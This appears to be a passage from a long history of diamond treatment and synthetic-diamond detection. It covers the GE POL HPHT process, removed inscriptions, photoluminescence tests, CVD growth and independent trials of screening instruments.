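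DiamondSure could test 10 to 15 stones a minute and required no judgement from its operator. DiamondView could test two or three a minute and required an operator who could read its images. DiamondSure was expected to cost a few thousand dollars, and DiamondView perhaps ten times as much.

De Beers had built both instruments before the trade had much need for them. As far as its researchers knew, the only near-colourless synthetics offered to the gem market by then were 100 Russian crystals at a Las Vegas trade show in May 1996. The largest weighed about 0.7 carats, and most were too flawed or misshapen to cut. De Beers was not yet selling the instruments, but it was lending them to major laboratories. GIA had begun trying DiamondSure as the first test for every diamond it received.

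## The General Electric treatment and its removable inscription, 1999 to 2001

On 1 March 1999 General Electric and the New York diamond company Lazare Kaplan International announced a process that could improve the colour of certain mined diamonds. It worked mainly on brown type IIa stones, which it could turn colourless. A Lazare Kaplan subsidiary in Antwerp, Pegasus Overseas Limited, would sell the treated stones. *Observations on GE-Processed Diamonds* (Moses, Shigley and colleagues, 1999) reports that Pegasus told the trade the change was permanent and that jewellers and gemologists with standard equipment would be unable to tell the stones from untreated ones. The company denied using any conventional treatment, such as irradiation or coating, but did not say what the process was.

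The change of colour was worth a lot of money. The trade magazine JCK bought one of the stones that year to photograph it, and reported the figures in *Identifying GE POL Diamonds*. The stone weighed 0.30 carats and had the colour grade E, one step below the top. The magazine guessed that it had been a visibly tinted M a few months earlier. The list price for a stone of that quality was $1,800 a carat for an E and $800 for an M. JCK paid $256 before shipping, less than half the list price of an untreated E. A seller who passed the stone off as untreated might therefore have asked up to twice as much for it.

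Others already knew how to do this. Gary Ralfe, the managing director of De Beers, told a trade meeting in Moscow that summer that his company had discovered long before how to improve type IIa diamonds in a way that, at the time, "left no signs for future detection". According to JCK's *Mystery Diamond Treatment Dominates GIA Symposium*, De Beers responded by keeping brown type IIa stones off the market for 20 years. Smith, Bosshart and colleagues (2000) recall in *GE POL Diamonds* that, around 1990, Russian colleagues told two gemologists at the Gübelin Gem Lab in Lucerne that they were lightening brown diamonds.

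### How the process removes brown

General Electric did not acknowledge until the autumn of 1999 that its process used high pressure and high temperature (HPHT). Brown type IIa diamonds get their colour from deformation that happened after the crystal grew, when forces in the earth bent it and made its layers slip past one another. Nobody knew in 2000 exactly how the slipping produced the colour.

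Smith and colleagues ran the first independent study of the same stones before and after treatment. They picked ten brown type IIa diamonds at random from the Pegasus stock and added one from the Gübelin laboratory's own collection as a control. They examined all 11 before and after General Electric treated them. The stones, which had ranged from a tinted N to a light brown, came back graded D to H, mostly in the colourless range. Two had broken in the press, although neither had shown a crack beforehand.

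X-ray images showed that the large-scale bending of the crystals had hardly changed, even though the brown colour had gone. The researchers concluded that the colour came from much smaller structures, perhaps vacancies and displaced atoms attached to the places where the crystal had slipped. These defects can move at high temperature, and when a displaced atom drops into a vacancy, both defects disappear.

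### The inscription

The trade immediately objected that the treatment was undetectable and that its sellers would not call it a treatment. The international jewellery federation CIBJO resolved that sellers should describe the stones as "treated" at every stage of sale, including to the consumer. The Jewelers Vigilance Committee, an American body that advises the trade on the law, complained that dealers could not know their obligations without knowing what the process was. In the spring of 1999, as Bates reported in *DiamondNotes*, Lazare Kaplan agreed to have "GE POL" laser-inscribed on the girdle of every stone.

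Pegasus also agreed to send the inscribed stones to GIA, which would mention the process on its grading reports. GIA received 960 of them between early May and the end of July. Pegasus began selling the stones in June.

On 23 June GIA told a session of its symposium in San Diego that some inscriptions had already been removed. People other than Pegasus had submitted several of the stones for grading with the letters partly or completely gone. Some stones still had fragments of letters, while on others the lettering had lost only its black appearance, which made it harder to see. A cutter can easily polish away a laser inscription because it is only a shallow mark on the surface.

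GIA recognised the stones because it had examined them a few weeks earlier and kept detailed data on each. It first saw one diamond in the spring, with its inscription. Six weeks later a different client submitted the same diamond, recut and without the inscription. GIA identified it and authorised a new inscription. In September a third client submitted it with the inscription removed again. JCK's *New Millennium Etched in Stone* describes the case and puts the number of such stones at about a dozen by the end of the year.

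A dozen is a little over 1% of the 960 stones that GIA had examined by August, but it is a minimum because it includes only stones that somebody sent back to the one laboratory that had records of them. A dealer could sell a polished stone without a report or take it to another laboratory, which would have no records to compare it with. GIA's spokeswoman said she could not guarantee that none had gone undetected.

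GIA tried to make removing the inscription unprofitable. From July 1999, it gave anyone who submitted a stone with its inscription removed 48 hours to agree to a new one. If the client refused, GIA would report the matter to the authorities and make it public. The World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which represents diamond exchanges, adopted a bylaw that classed removal as a deceptive practice.

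Lazare Kaplan decided to start supplying the stones directly to retailers, partly so that fewer middlemen could polish off the inscription. Bates noted in *Lazare Kaplan Takes the Wraps Off Mystery Diamond Treatment* that General Electric's warranty lapsed if the inscription disappeared. By early 2001, according to JCK's *Whatever Became of Pegasus?*, GIA had not found a de-inscribed stone for months. The new sales route may well explain this, but GIA would also have found none if the people removing inscriptions had learned to avoid its laboratory.

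### What GIA could see in 858 stones

The submissions gave GIA an unusually large set of stones known to be treated. By 15 July it had entered 858 of them in its database. Moses and colleagues reported that 99% were type IIa, whereas most of the near-colourless diamonds that GIA sees are type Ia. Four-fifths had colour grades from D to G, and 61% were in the top clarity grades. More than three-quarters had visible graining, a pattern of fine lines or bands inside the diamond, and 45% looked slightly hazy. In 103 stones, small cracks surrounded a crystal enclosed in the diamond.

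Moses and colleagues wrote that they had found no definitive feature that an instrument could measure, and that the inscription might be the best way to recognise the treated stones. They also could not tell whether the process had created the graining and other features or whether General Electric had chosen stones that already had them.

The Gübelin study largely answered that question a year later. Graining and strain were nearly the same before and after treatment, so they came mostly from the brown starting material. They were still useful clues, because untreated colourless type IIa diamonds have them less often, but General Electric could avoid them by choosing different stones. By 2000 its scientists had told Smith and colleagues that almost all production was of very high clarity, that the strongest strain patterns no longer occurred, and that they had stopped making the yellowish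 lower colours. Several of the clues in GIA's study therefore applied to stones that General Electric was no longer making.

In the autumn of 1999, after looking at a small number of stones, JCK proposed its own visual test, which was to place a type IIa diamond between crossed polarising filters and look for the bright colours that strain produces. The magazine reasoned that heat would relieve the strain, so a stone without strain colours might be treated. GIA's chief gemologist doubted that graining could prove treatment, with or without the colours. The larger samples were evidence against JCK's reasoning. Most of GIA's 858 stones had moderate to strong strain patterns, and in the Gübelin stones the colours became slightly stronger after treatment. A jeweller who relied on the test would have judged many treated stones to be untreated.

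### The 575 and 637 nm lines

In the spring of 2000, two De Beers researchers, Fisher and Spits, described a test that needed neither the inscription nor GIA's database. *Spectroscopic Evidence of GE POL HPHT-Treated Natural Type IIA Diamonds* (2000) used photoluminescence to compare treated stones with untreated ones of the same type and similar appearance. According to GIA's *An Introduction to Photoluminescence Spectroscopy for Diamond and Its Applications in Gemology*, photoluminescence can reveal nitrogen that an infrared spectrometer misses, because it detects defects at concentrations below ten per billion carbon atoms.

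The test relies on the nitrogen-vacancy centre, a single nitrogen atom next to an empty site in the crystal. Under a green laser, neutral centres emit light at 575 nm and negatively charged ones at 637 nm. The examiner cools the stone with liquid nitrogen because at room temperature the 575 nm line merges with an unrelated line only 1 nm away.

HPHT treatment breaks up many of these centres, so both lines weaken, but the 575 nm line weakens more. This is probably because the treatment also leaves isolated nitrogen atoms, which readily give electrons to neutral centres and make them charged. Fisher and Spits thought the isolated nitrogen came from pairs of nitrogen atoms that had split, while Smith and colleagues thought it came from the nitrogen-vacancy centres themselves.

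Smith and colleagues saw the reversal in the stones that General Electric had treated for them.

| Feature in the Gübelin study | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 575 nm line divided by that of the 637 nm line | 1.7 to 7.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Light from H3 defects (a vacancy with a pair of nitrogen atoms) | Prominent | Gone or only a trace |
| Ultraviolet absorption from isolated nitrogen | Not seen | Faint to weak in all 11 stones |

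The ranges do not overlap, but they come from nine stones at most, because under the green laser one of the 11 lacked the 575 nm line before treatment and the control stone had neither line. The "before" figures also come from brown diamonds, whereas a laboratory has to distinguish treated colourless stones from stones that were always colourless, which may have different ratios from brown ones. Smith and colleagues had also examined many untreated colourless stones, but they published no rate of false passes or false alarms. They called a ratio below 1 a very good, though not conclusive, indication of treatment.

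Fisher and Spits had also been cautious, reporting nitrogen-vacancy centres in "most, but not all" of the treated stones and describing the ratio as a potential means of separation. De Beers claimed only that it could detect the "vast majority" of them. The SSEF Swiss Gemmological Institute in Basel, which had developed a similar method and worked from a limited sample, claimed it could identify every one, according to JCK's *Swiss Gem Lab Claims Foolproof ‘Pegasus’ Detection*.

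General Electric disputed all of this. Thomas Anthony, one of its scientists, guessed that 90% of the stones were still undetectable. In JCK's *DiamondNotes*, he argued that De Beers had mostly studied low-colour stones that General Electric no longer made, and that the better stones the company now bought contained no nitrogen. David Hall, whose Utah company NovaDiamond also treated diamonds, replied that every stone suitable for the process had at least a trace of nitrogen.

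The Gübelin results are hard to reconcile with Anthony's figure. The ten stones from Pegasus were a random sample, they had high colour grades after treatment, and at least nine of them contained nitrogen-vacancy centres. If only one stone in ten had contained these centres, the chance of finding them in at least nine of the ten would have been less than one in a hundred million. However, the control stone fits his description. It was the purest of the 11, the treatment raised it to D, and it had neither line before or after treatment. Anthony was probably right that some stones would escape this test, but he probably overestimated how many.

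### How long the test took

The dates allow a rough measurement of the delay between the treatment and a test for it.

| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1999 | General Electric and Lazare Kaplan announce the process | 0 |
| Early May 1999 | GIA begins to receive inscribed stones | 2 |
| 23 June 1999 | GIA discloses that people have removed inscriptions | Almost 4 |
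| Autumn 1999 | GIA publishes its study of 858 stones, without an instrumental test | 6 to 9 |
| Spring 2000 | Fisher and Spits publish the 575/637 nm test | 12 to 15 |
| Autumn 2000 | Smith and colleagues publish their before-and-after study | 18 to 21 |

A little over a year is quick compared with the more than fifty years between Crookes first colouring diamonds with radium and Crowningshield publishing the 595 nm line. But that time is counted from an announcement that General Electric chose to make. The company then supplied hundreds of stones that GIA knew to be treated, and later let the Gübelin researchers follow individual diamonds through the process. De Beers could make its own treated stones for research.

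The delay was about ten years if counted from when the Russian researchers could first do the treatment, and about twenty if counted from when De Beers could. Hall said in 2001 that HPHT treatment "had been going on for a while" before his company and General Electric took it up. If he was right, some dealers had sold treated stones as untreated before laboratories had reason to look for them.

### Why laboratories combine evidence and withhold some of it

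Smith and colleagues concluded that no single property could separate the treated stones from untreated ones. They recommended that examiners first establish that a stone is type IIa, then look at its inclusions and graining and record its luminescence under at least two lasers, one ultraviolet and one green.

Some features indicate that a stone has never been through the press. For instance, defects along the slip planes produce a line at 490.7 nm under the ultraviolet laser, and the treatment destroyed this line in every Gübelin stone that had it. A colourless diamond with the line is therefore almost certainly untreated. Smith and colleagues considered such evidence just as important as signs of treatment, because very few of the high-colour type IIa stones on the market were treated.

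Combining features also makes the test harder to defeat. Heat acts on every defect in the crystal at once, so a treater who changed the treatment to remove one sign would probably alter others. Anthony warned that publishing the De Beers method could prompt dishonest treaters to alter the nitrogen-vacancy centres, which he called "pretty easy to get rid of", but he did not publish a way of doing it. Fisher and Spits suggested that a complete absence of luminescence might itself indicate treatment.

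Laboratories also protect their tests by keeping parts of them secret. *Basic elements of photoluminescence spectroscopy in gemology* (2018), from an Italian gemological journal, explains that researchers often withhold their most sensitive data so that treaters cannot develop countermeasures. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how often a laboratory is wrong. The same paper adds that gemologists soon found exceptions to the rule based on the two lines, especially among almost completely colourless stones.

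General Electric eventually patented its own detection method. Anthony had said in 2000 that the company was looking for one, but that every promising idea "blows up on us". In April 2002 he and his co-inventors received the US patent *Method of Detection of Natural Diamonds That Have Been Processed*.

### Treaters outside the agreement

The inscription agreement covered only the stones that General Electric treated. In 2000 JCK's *Gubelin Gem Lab Concludes Study of GE POL Diamonds* reported that the Russians could also decolourise type IIa diamonds, and that treaters in Sweden, Israel, Japan and elsewhere in the United States reportedly could too.

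Some companies disclosed the treatment. NovaDiamond turned brown type Ia stones yellow-green and planned to have its name inscribed on them. Those stones were also easier to recognise as treated. In *Identification of HPHT-Treated Yellow to Green Diamonds*, Reinitz, Buerki and colleagues (2000) examined examples from three companies and found strong colour, brown or yellow graining, a green glow in ordinary light and visible damage from heating.

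Smith and colleagues found that samples of the Russian treated stones had the same luminescence as General Electric's diamonds, so the same test would work on them. They also wrote that some Russian treated stones were entering international trade without proper disclosure. Early in 2001, however, GIA said in JCK's *GIA* that it had found no evidence of anyone else secretly whitening diamonds, and that other treaters seemed to be working mostly on coloured ones. Both accounts could be true if the undisclosed Russian stones were mainly yellow or green.

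That summer GIA and another New York laboratory, the European Gemological Laboratory (EGL), detected a handful of treated diamonds that dealers had submitted without knowing they were treated. They were the first undisclosed HPHT stones GIA had seen since the ones with polished-off inscriptions. JCK's *The Heat—and Pressure—Is On* (2001) listed Russia and China as the most frequently mentioned sources, followed by India, Israel and the United States. Hall, a competitor with no way to count the treated diamonds on the market, guessed that they were worth $20 million to $50 million and were mostly coloured and mostly undisclosed.

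The equipment was easy to get. About 2,000 suitable presses existed, and a used one cost around $100,000 because industry no longer wanted it. The instrument laboratories used to measure the nitrogen-vacancy lines cost $250,000. The supply of brown type IIa stones limited the trade in colourless diamonds more than the price of a press did, and even General Electric could find only a few thousand a year. However, treaters had learned by 2001 that they could also whiten the rare type Ia stones in which all the nitrogen is in four-atom clusters.

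By 2002 EGL was seeing about 300 treated stones a month from at least ten producers, according to JCK's *HPHT Heats Up*. About 30% of them arrived without the treatment being disclosed. Some treaters boasted that laboratories missed between 10% and 50% of their stones, but a De Beers scientist dismissed the claim as baseless. The hardest cases were flawless D-colour diamonds, which have no inclusions and hardly any impurities to examine. For some of these, EGL was considering calling the origin of the colour "undetermined", as Crowningshield had done for the 19-carat yellow diamond in 1956.

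## CVD diamonds, small stones and mass screening, 2003 to 2026

De Beers had tested its first instruments, DiamondSure and DiamondView, only on synthetics made in high-pressure, high-temperature (HPHT) presses. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) dates from 1952, but for half a century it produced almost nothing that a jeweller could use. GIA received its first faceted CVD diamond, for research, in 2003. By about 2016, clients had sent its laboratories more CVD synthetics than HPHT ones, and several of the features that gemologists relied on to recognise CVD stones were fading.

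### How CVD stones became large and colourless

Until about 2010, the CVD diamonds that GIA saw were mostly brown and typically under half a carat. Most that clients submit now weigh more than 3 carats. The record for the largest faceted CVD diamond rose from 16.41 carats in January 2022 to 75.33 carats by the middle of 2024. The Indian company Ethereal Green Diamond reportedly took nine months to grow the crystal for the 75.33-carat stone.

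To make large stones, growers needed large, well-prepared seed plates, which became much easier to get. Crystal quality deteriorates as the layer thickens, so most growers build a large stone in several stages. GIA has counted close to ten stages in some stones.

Colour took longer to improve. Clusters of empty sites in the crystal, and some defects that contain nitrogen, make CVD diamond brown. For years most of the stones GIA received had colour grades between G and N, and in the mid-2010s many were greyish, probably because of tiny particles of non-diamond carbon. The share of colourless stones (grades D to F) rose sharply in 2020, as established growers improved their methods and new ones entered the business.

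About 80% of the CVD diamonds that GIA has received since 2020 had been heat-treated after growth, mainly because growing a brown stone quickly and then heating it above 1,600 °C, in a press or a low-pressure furnace, can be cheaper than growing a colourless one slowly. The 80% covers only stones that somebody paid GIA to examine, so the share among cheaper synthetics may differ.

### The silicon line near 737 nm

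Growers made these changes to please buyers, not to deceive anyone. Most sell their stones openly as synthetic, and nearly all the synthetics that come to GIA for a report carry an inscription that identifies them. But the defects that tint or cloud a crystal are often the ones a laboratory looks for, so growing a better stone also removes evidence that it is synthetic. This can help a dishonest seller pass it off as natural.

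The plasma in a CVD reactor wears away quartz windows and other parts that contain silicon, and some of the silicon ends up in the diamond, where it forms silicon-vacancy defects. Under a laser, these defects emit a pair of lines at 736.6 and 736.9 nm. Gemologists long treated this pair as a dependable sign of CVD growth, although it also occurs in a few natural stones. GIA has found that a growing share of CVD stones show the lines very faintly or not at all. This is probably just because growers now run cleaner reactors.

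Cooling a diamond makes weak spectral lines easier to see. *Beyond the Four Cs Basics Towards Core Diamond Values* describes a test on 150 CVD melee stones, some of which had fluorescence colours that screening devices handle badly. One glowed purple and had no afterglow. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the silicon lines and a second feature at 467 nm together identified all 150. The account also promotes the instrument used for the measurements, and because the stones came from one parcel, they may have come from very few growers.

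A laboratory can also map a stone instead of measuring one spot. Photoluminescence mapping collects thousands of spectra across the surface in under ten minutes, so it can find a defect that occurs only in patches. If the silicon is absent, neither method helps, and the examiner has to rely on other defects or the growth pattern.

### Layers that no longer show

Each time a grower stops and restarts the growth of a CVD crystal, the new layer takes up slightly different impurities. Under DiamondView's deep ultraviolet light, the layers usually appear as parallel bands, which natural diamonds don't have.

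The Texas company Plasmability has grown stones up to 9 millimetres thick in a single step. GIA tested a few thousand of them, about 85% of which were colourless without any later heating. It inspected several hundred under deep ultraviolet and found no growth layers in any. They were still easy to recognise as synthetic, because nitrogen-vacancy centres gave them a red-orange glow and their spectra had a weak pair of lines at 596 and 597 nm. Such stones are rare. Among the CVD diamonds of 8 carats or more that clients had sent to GIA, fewer than 1% had grown without interruption.

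Some CVD diamonds are harder to identify because their fluorescence closely resembles that of natural type II diamonds. GIA examined some of these stones using cathodoluminescence, the light a diamond gives off under an electron beam. The images showed CVD growth features that deep ultraviolet had not reliably revealed. Few gemological laboratories use this method routinely, so a smaller laboratory with only a DiamondView may struggle to identify a stone that GIA can.

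Using deep ultraviolet, GIA also found logos and numbers in two CVD diamonds that looked blank to the eye and under a microscope. It does not know how the makers produced the marks, but they were probably meant for tracking.

### Afterglow and irradiation

Colourless HPHT synthetics can be detected another way, because they usually keep glowing blue-green long after an ultraviolet lamp is switched off. The ultraviolet light moves electric charges to defects that trap them, and the stone glows as the charges escape and recombine. Physicists have not settled exactly which defects take part.

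In April 2018 the Hong Kong company Diamond Services warned that irradiation could suppress this afterglow. Robinson (2018), in *Irradiated HPHT-Grown Diamonds Might Escape Detection As Synthetics, Says Lab*, reported the company's claim that many screening devices working at room temperature might miss the treated stones. This change is harder to explain as an improvement, because treaters normally irradiate diamonds to colour them, and a dose too low to colour a stone has no obvious benefit for an honest seller. But Diamond Services did not show that anyone was selling such stones as natural.

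The large laboratories replied within days. According to Rapaport's *Labs Refute Claims HPHT Escaping Detection*, De Beers's grading unit said that four of its instruments could screen irradiated HPHT stones at room temperature. GIA said the same of its iD100 screening device, but agreed that devices relying on afterglow might miss some. Joseph Kuzi, who founded Diamond Services, said he had never called the stones undetectable. He recommended testing them at liquid-nitrogen temperature or using Raman spectroscopy, which analyses scattered laser light.

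The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Later experiments, including GIA's own, confirmed that a low dose of radiation can reduce or remove the afterglow. But DiamondSure tests for a nitrogen defect that these synthetics don't have, and removing the afterglow doesn't add it. Irradiation can also leave evidence. GIA recently received five HPHT synthetics containing isolated vacancies, which are unusual in colourless HPHT stones, and attributed the vacancies to irradiation after growth.

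Afterglow causes false alarms too. A 2.50-carat, D-colour diamond at GIA's Dubai laboratory glowed for more than a minute, as strongly as many HPHT synthetics do. Rapaport's *Natural Diamond’s UV Afterglow Prompts GIA to Check If It’s Synthetic* reports that GIA confirmed the stone was natural from images of its growth pattern and the fact that it showed only trace signs of nickel.

### Synthetic layers on natural diamonds

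Researchers have grown CVD films on natural diamonds since the early 1960s. In 2017 GIA received the first such gem from a client. *A Synthetic Diamond Overgrowth on a Natural Diamond* describes a distinct boundary, visible through the lower part of the stone, with a cloudy inclusion trapped along it. The stone had the strain pattern of a natural type Ia diamond.

A boron-bearing film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick can turn a colourless diamond blue. Rapaport's *GIA Spots Natural-Synthetic Hybrid Diamond* describes a 0.64-carat example that showed both the nitrogen absorption of a type Ia stone and the boron absorption of a type IIb stone, a combination rare in nature. Other makers have tried to add weight, and one finished 0.11-carat gem was 64% synthetic.

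A colourless CVD layer on a colourless natural type Ia diamond is harder to screen for. In *Gemological studies of Hybrid Diamonds (Natural + CVD synthetics)*, Kitawaki, Emori and colleagues (2023) set out to grow layers 2 millimetres thick to learn whether the process could be commercially practical, then cut and polished the stones. The hybrids passed three standard screening tests, which measured infrared absorption, the 415 nm nitrogen defect, and how well ultraviolet light gets through the stone.

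All three tests failed because they send light through the body of the stone, where it meets the nitrogen clusters of the natural part. A dealer who used all three would therefore have been no safer than with one. Photoluminescence and deep ultraviolet imaging, which images only the surface, both revealed the synthetic layer.

Cost is currently the main protection. The grower has to buy a natural diamond and control its temperature precisely in the reactor, and the added weight brings in little profit. A cut stone's facets also slope away from the direction in which CVD diamond grows well, which limits how thick the added layer can be.

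### A type Ia CVD diamond

A synthetic that was type Ia throughout would pass the usual screens even if it contained no natural diamond. National Jeweler's *GIA's synthetic detection device debuts* (2014) reports that GIA's Tom Moses said in January 2014 that the laboratory had recently found a CVD diamond of this type. The article does not name the test that identified it, but GIA must have relied on something other than the stone's type, which pointed towards a mined origin.

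Ten years later GIA still described all colourless synthetics as type II. To make a colourless type Ia synthetic, a grower would have to let nitrogen into the crystal and then get nearly all of it to cluster. There is one reported example, but it doesn't show that anyone can make such stones cheaply.

After reviewing tens of thousands of synthetics, GIA's researchers concluded in 2024 that a combination of features could still establish whether a diamond was natural, and warned against relying on any single feature. They called identification easy with their advanced methods. The cases above support their conclusions, since in nearly every one a second or third test succeeded where the first had failed. However, their database of synthetics unavoidably omits any that GIA mistook for natural.

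### Screening melee by machine

GIA's methods are too slow and expensive for large parcels of melee. A tiny stone takes two to three times as long to analyse as a half-carat one, and it seldom has an inscription. Most synthetic melee comes from China, where growers use HPHT presses to make thousands of nearly colourless crystals at once from microscopic seeds.

In 2012, an Antwerp laboratory found hundreds of undisclosed synthetics in a single parcel. Two years later, GIA launched a screening device called DiamondCheck. It cost $23,900 and took up to ten seconds per stone, but the operator had to insert each diamond by hand. De Beers began supplying an automatic machine for melee (small diamonds) the same year.

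The operator of an automatic screener pours in a batch of loose stones of similar size. The machine feeds them past its sensors one by one and drops each into a bin for natural diamonds, synthetics, simulants or referrals. The University of Antwerp's *Project ASSURE Diamond Verification Instrument Standard Test Results* (2023) measured the AMS2, De Beers' second model, at 1,847 stones an hour. GIA's iD100, which requires an operator to hold up each stone individually, processed 208. A parcel of 10,000 would take over five hours on the AMS2 and 48 on the iD100.

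It is unclear how much of the mixing is deliberate. In Rapaport's *Detecting Lab-Grown Diamonds That Deceive*, Tehmasp Printer, who ran the International Gemological Institute, recalled that 95% of parcels contained undisclosed synthetics ten years earlier, and said the figure was half a percent in 2024. He attributed most of the remaining cases to mistakes. Angelo Palmieri of the GCAL laboratory said it found natural diamonds in synthetic jewellery as often as the reverse. This supports Printer's explanation, because nobody gains by hiding a more expensive stone among cheaper ones. However, neither man published counts, and laboratories test only the goods people choose to send them.

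### Time-gated luminescence

The AMS2 tests for a feature that natural diamonds have and synthetics lack, so it does not need to find a particular synthetic trace. De Beers researchers described the method in 2020. A lamp flashes deep ultraviolet light at the stone for about three millionths of a second. A synchronised camera takes one image during the flash and another at least a fraction of a millisecond after it.

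During the flash, a typical natural type IIa diamond gives off bright blue light from places where the crystal layers have slipped. This light hides a much weaker blue glow, centred on 455 nm, which outlasts the flash. In a typical stone, the weak glow falls to about 37% of its starting strength in 8.8 milliseconds. Type Ia diamonds have the delayed glow too, although in one that the researchers examined, the blue light during the flash came from the 415 nm nitrogen defect. DiamondView cannot show the delayed glow because its lamp and camera are not synchronised.

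The instrument passes a diamond as natural if it detects the delayed blue glow. Otherwise, the stone needs further testing. About 0.5% of natural diamonds also have a green glow that can obscure the blue one, but the green fades faster, so the operator can wait two milliseconds and look again. Natural type IIb stones glow turquoise, as many HPHT synthetics do, so they also need further testing.

De Beers reported that tests on more than 20 million colourless diamonds had confirmed the principle, though it did not say how many were synthetic. In independent tests, fewer than 1% of natural stones lacked the delayed blue glow. Unlike the signal DiamondSure uses, this glow has a cause that researchers do not fully understand, so nobody can estimate how hard the glow would be to reproduce.

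The same images revealed an unexpected trace of heat treatment. CVD diamonds that had been heated to around 1,700 °C gave off green light at 499 nm, from a defect that the heating creates. One commercial stone, from Gemesis, had patches of blue fluorescence that could have passed for those of a natural type IIa diamond on a low-resolution instrument. Heating had improved the stone's colour, but it had also made its delayed glow green instead of blue.

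### The ASSURE tests

Manufacturers' claims about such devices were hard to compare until 2019, when the Diamond Producers Association, now the Natural Diamond Council, published the first results of its ASSURE programme. The testing company UL tried each instrument on about 1,000 natural diamonds and 200 synthetics, and also on 200 simulants if the manufacturer claimed it could detect them. The organisers chose difficult stones and warned, JCK reported, that a 1% false-pass rate on this sample did not mean that a device would pass 1% of the synthetics on the market.

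Price was a poor guide to how well a device caught synthetics. The $9,999 device in the Natural Diamond Council's *G-Certain* passed 17.6% of the synthetics in the main sample as natural, about 35 stones, and referred only 0.2% of the natural diamonds for further testing. National Jeweler's *A Detection Dictionary* lists a $599 Presidium screener that passed no synthetics as natural but referred 15.5% of natural stones, so a dealer using it would have to send far more stones to a laboratory.

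The operator could matter as much as the device. In UL's *Project ASSURE Diamond Verification Instrument Standard Report* (2019), an expert and a novice both used Yehuda's Sherlock Holmes detector, which shows images of fluorescence and afterglow for the user to judge. The expert caught all 200 synthetics but called about 25 natural diamonds synthetic. The novice called only about five natural diamonds synthetic but passed nine synthetics as natural. Most of those nine came from a supplementary set of about 50 synthetics, of which the novice missed one in seven. News reports gave the expert's perfect score on synthetics.

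ASSURE 2.0, which began in 2022, uses only novices. Its main sample contains 350 natural diamonds, 100 synthetics and 50 simulants, and the laboratory tests it three times. Some of the synthetics are types that growers have not yet sold to jewellers. The table gives results for loose stones in this sample. Its "false alarms" include every natural diamond that the instrument either referred or misidentified.

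| Instrument | Listed price | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS2 | $45,000 | 0% | 0.7% |
| ASDI-500 | – | 0% | 1.6% |
| Sherlock Holmes 4.0 | $6,745 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Aura v2 | $8,000 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| DiamondProof | $5,500 | 0% | 5.1% |
| DiamondSure | $18,200 | 0% | 5.3% |
| Belize PRO | $1,299 | 0% | 6.2% |
| APEX | $1,099 | 0% | 6.9% |
| iD100 | $5,695 | 0% | 10.4% |

The only false-pass rate above zero, in Natural Diamond Council's *Aura v2*, amounts to about seven wrong readings out of 300. The zeros are reassuring, but as in DiamondSure's first trials, about 100 synthetics are too few to rule out a false-pass rate of up to 3%. Running the same 100 three times shows consistency but doesn't test new kinds of synthetic.

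False alarm rates vary much more. Suppose a parcel of 10,000 melee stones contains 100 synthetics. At the rates in the table, the AMS2 would refer about 170 stones for further examination and the iD100 about 1,130. An ordinary parcel would probably produce fewer referrals. The iD100 did worse on the smallest stones, referring 13.6% of them, according to Natural Diamond Council figures.

The iD100 had referred only 3.3% under the first version of the programme. The increase could reflect the new sample, a change to the device, or both. The new sample alone does not seem to raise every instrument's referral rate, since the AMS2 stayed at 0.7% and the DiamondSure rose only from 4.7% to the 5.3% reported in Natural Diamond Council's *De Beers Group Ignite DiamondSure* (2022).

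Stones set in jewellery can be harder to test. The Natural Diamond Council's *Gemlogis BELIZE PRO* (2026) gives a referral rate of 14.4% for mounted natural diamonds, more than twice the rate for loose ones. The similarly priced device in the Council's *GemTrue APEX* (2026) referred 4.1% of mounted natural diamonds but misidentified a further 3.3%.

Yehuda's newer detector did better than the 2019 one when a novice used it. In the Natural Diamond Council's *Sherlock Holmes 4.0*, it had no false passes but misclassified 7.4% of the smallest natural diamonds as synthetic. The device has no "refer" category, so a user who trusts the result would reject those stones without further testing.

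The most recent of these laboratory reports, Bonas' *Project ASSURE Diamond Verification Instrument Standard Test Results* (2026), covers November 2025 tests of the ASDI-500, an automatic machine for stones as small as 0.5 millimetres across. The machine referred every synthetic diamond for further testing. Its false-alarm rate was 0.9% for stones between 1 and 2 millimetres and 2.6% for those below 1 millimetre, though the laboratory ran the smallest stones only once.

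### Stuller's 20 million tests and the "stealth" stones

The jewellery manufacturer Stuller, in Louisiana, probably has the largest publicly discussed screening record outside De Beers. When it bought one of the first De Beers melee screeners, none of the larger diamonds it had sent to laboratories had proved synthetic, according to National Jeweler's *Stuller acquires De Beers melee screener*. By 2024 it was testing more than 5 million stones a year and finding undisclosed synthetics every day. About 1% of the stones tested, or 50,000 a year, went to a laboratory.

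Stuller tests each stone with at least two technologies. Guy Borenstein, who directs the company's gemological research, explained in *Lab-Grown Diamond Screening* (2022) that using only one is a problem because most screeners check a single property, usually one connected with nitrogen. A second device therefore helps most if it measures a different property, as the hybrid diamonds showed.

Borenstein (2026) presented a review of 20 million screening tests at an industry conference in September 2026. He covered blind spots in current devices and new kinds of HPHT and CVD melee that are hard for them to screen. The published summary of the talk confirms that a very large user has found weaknesses, but gives no error rates and does not name the devices.

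Three months earlier, Yehuda had announced an update to its AI-based detector to recognise "stealth" CVD diamonds that older devices might miss. Diamond World's *Yehuda Updates AI Diamond Detector to Identify New ‘Stealth’ CVD Laboratory-Grown Diamonds* reports that the company had evaluated the system on hundreds of thousands of stones. Yehuda sells the detector, and its announcement included no spectra, diamond types or error rates.

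Laboratory evidence makes part of the claim plausible. GIA has seen CVD diamonds that fluoresce like natural type II stones, and the Gemesis diamond in the De Beers study could have misled an instrument that treated blue fluorescence as a sign that a stone was natural. However, neither laboratory was describing the stones Yehuda had in mind, and both could identify the stones they examined as synthetic.

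The risk depends on what an older device measures. A user who judges fluorescence by eye, as owners of Yehuda's earlier detectors do, could mistake a "stealth" stone for a natural one. A screener that looks for clustered nitrogen should refer the stone for further testing whatever its fluorescence, provided it is type II like nearly all other colourless synthetics. If some "stealth" stones were type Ia, many more devices could miss them, but neither Yehuda nor a laboratory has reported any.

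Many jewellers would miss even an ordinary synthetic because they don't test at all. Borenstein recalled in 2024 that when he first asked the jewellers at his annual workshop who was screening for synthetics, one raised a hand. Five years later, he said, most still weren't checking.

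## Counterfeit inscriptions and disguised rough diamonds, 2017 to 2026

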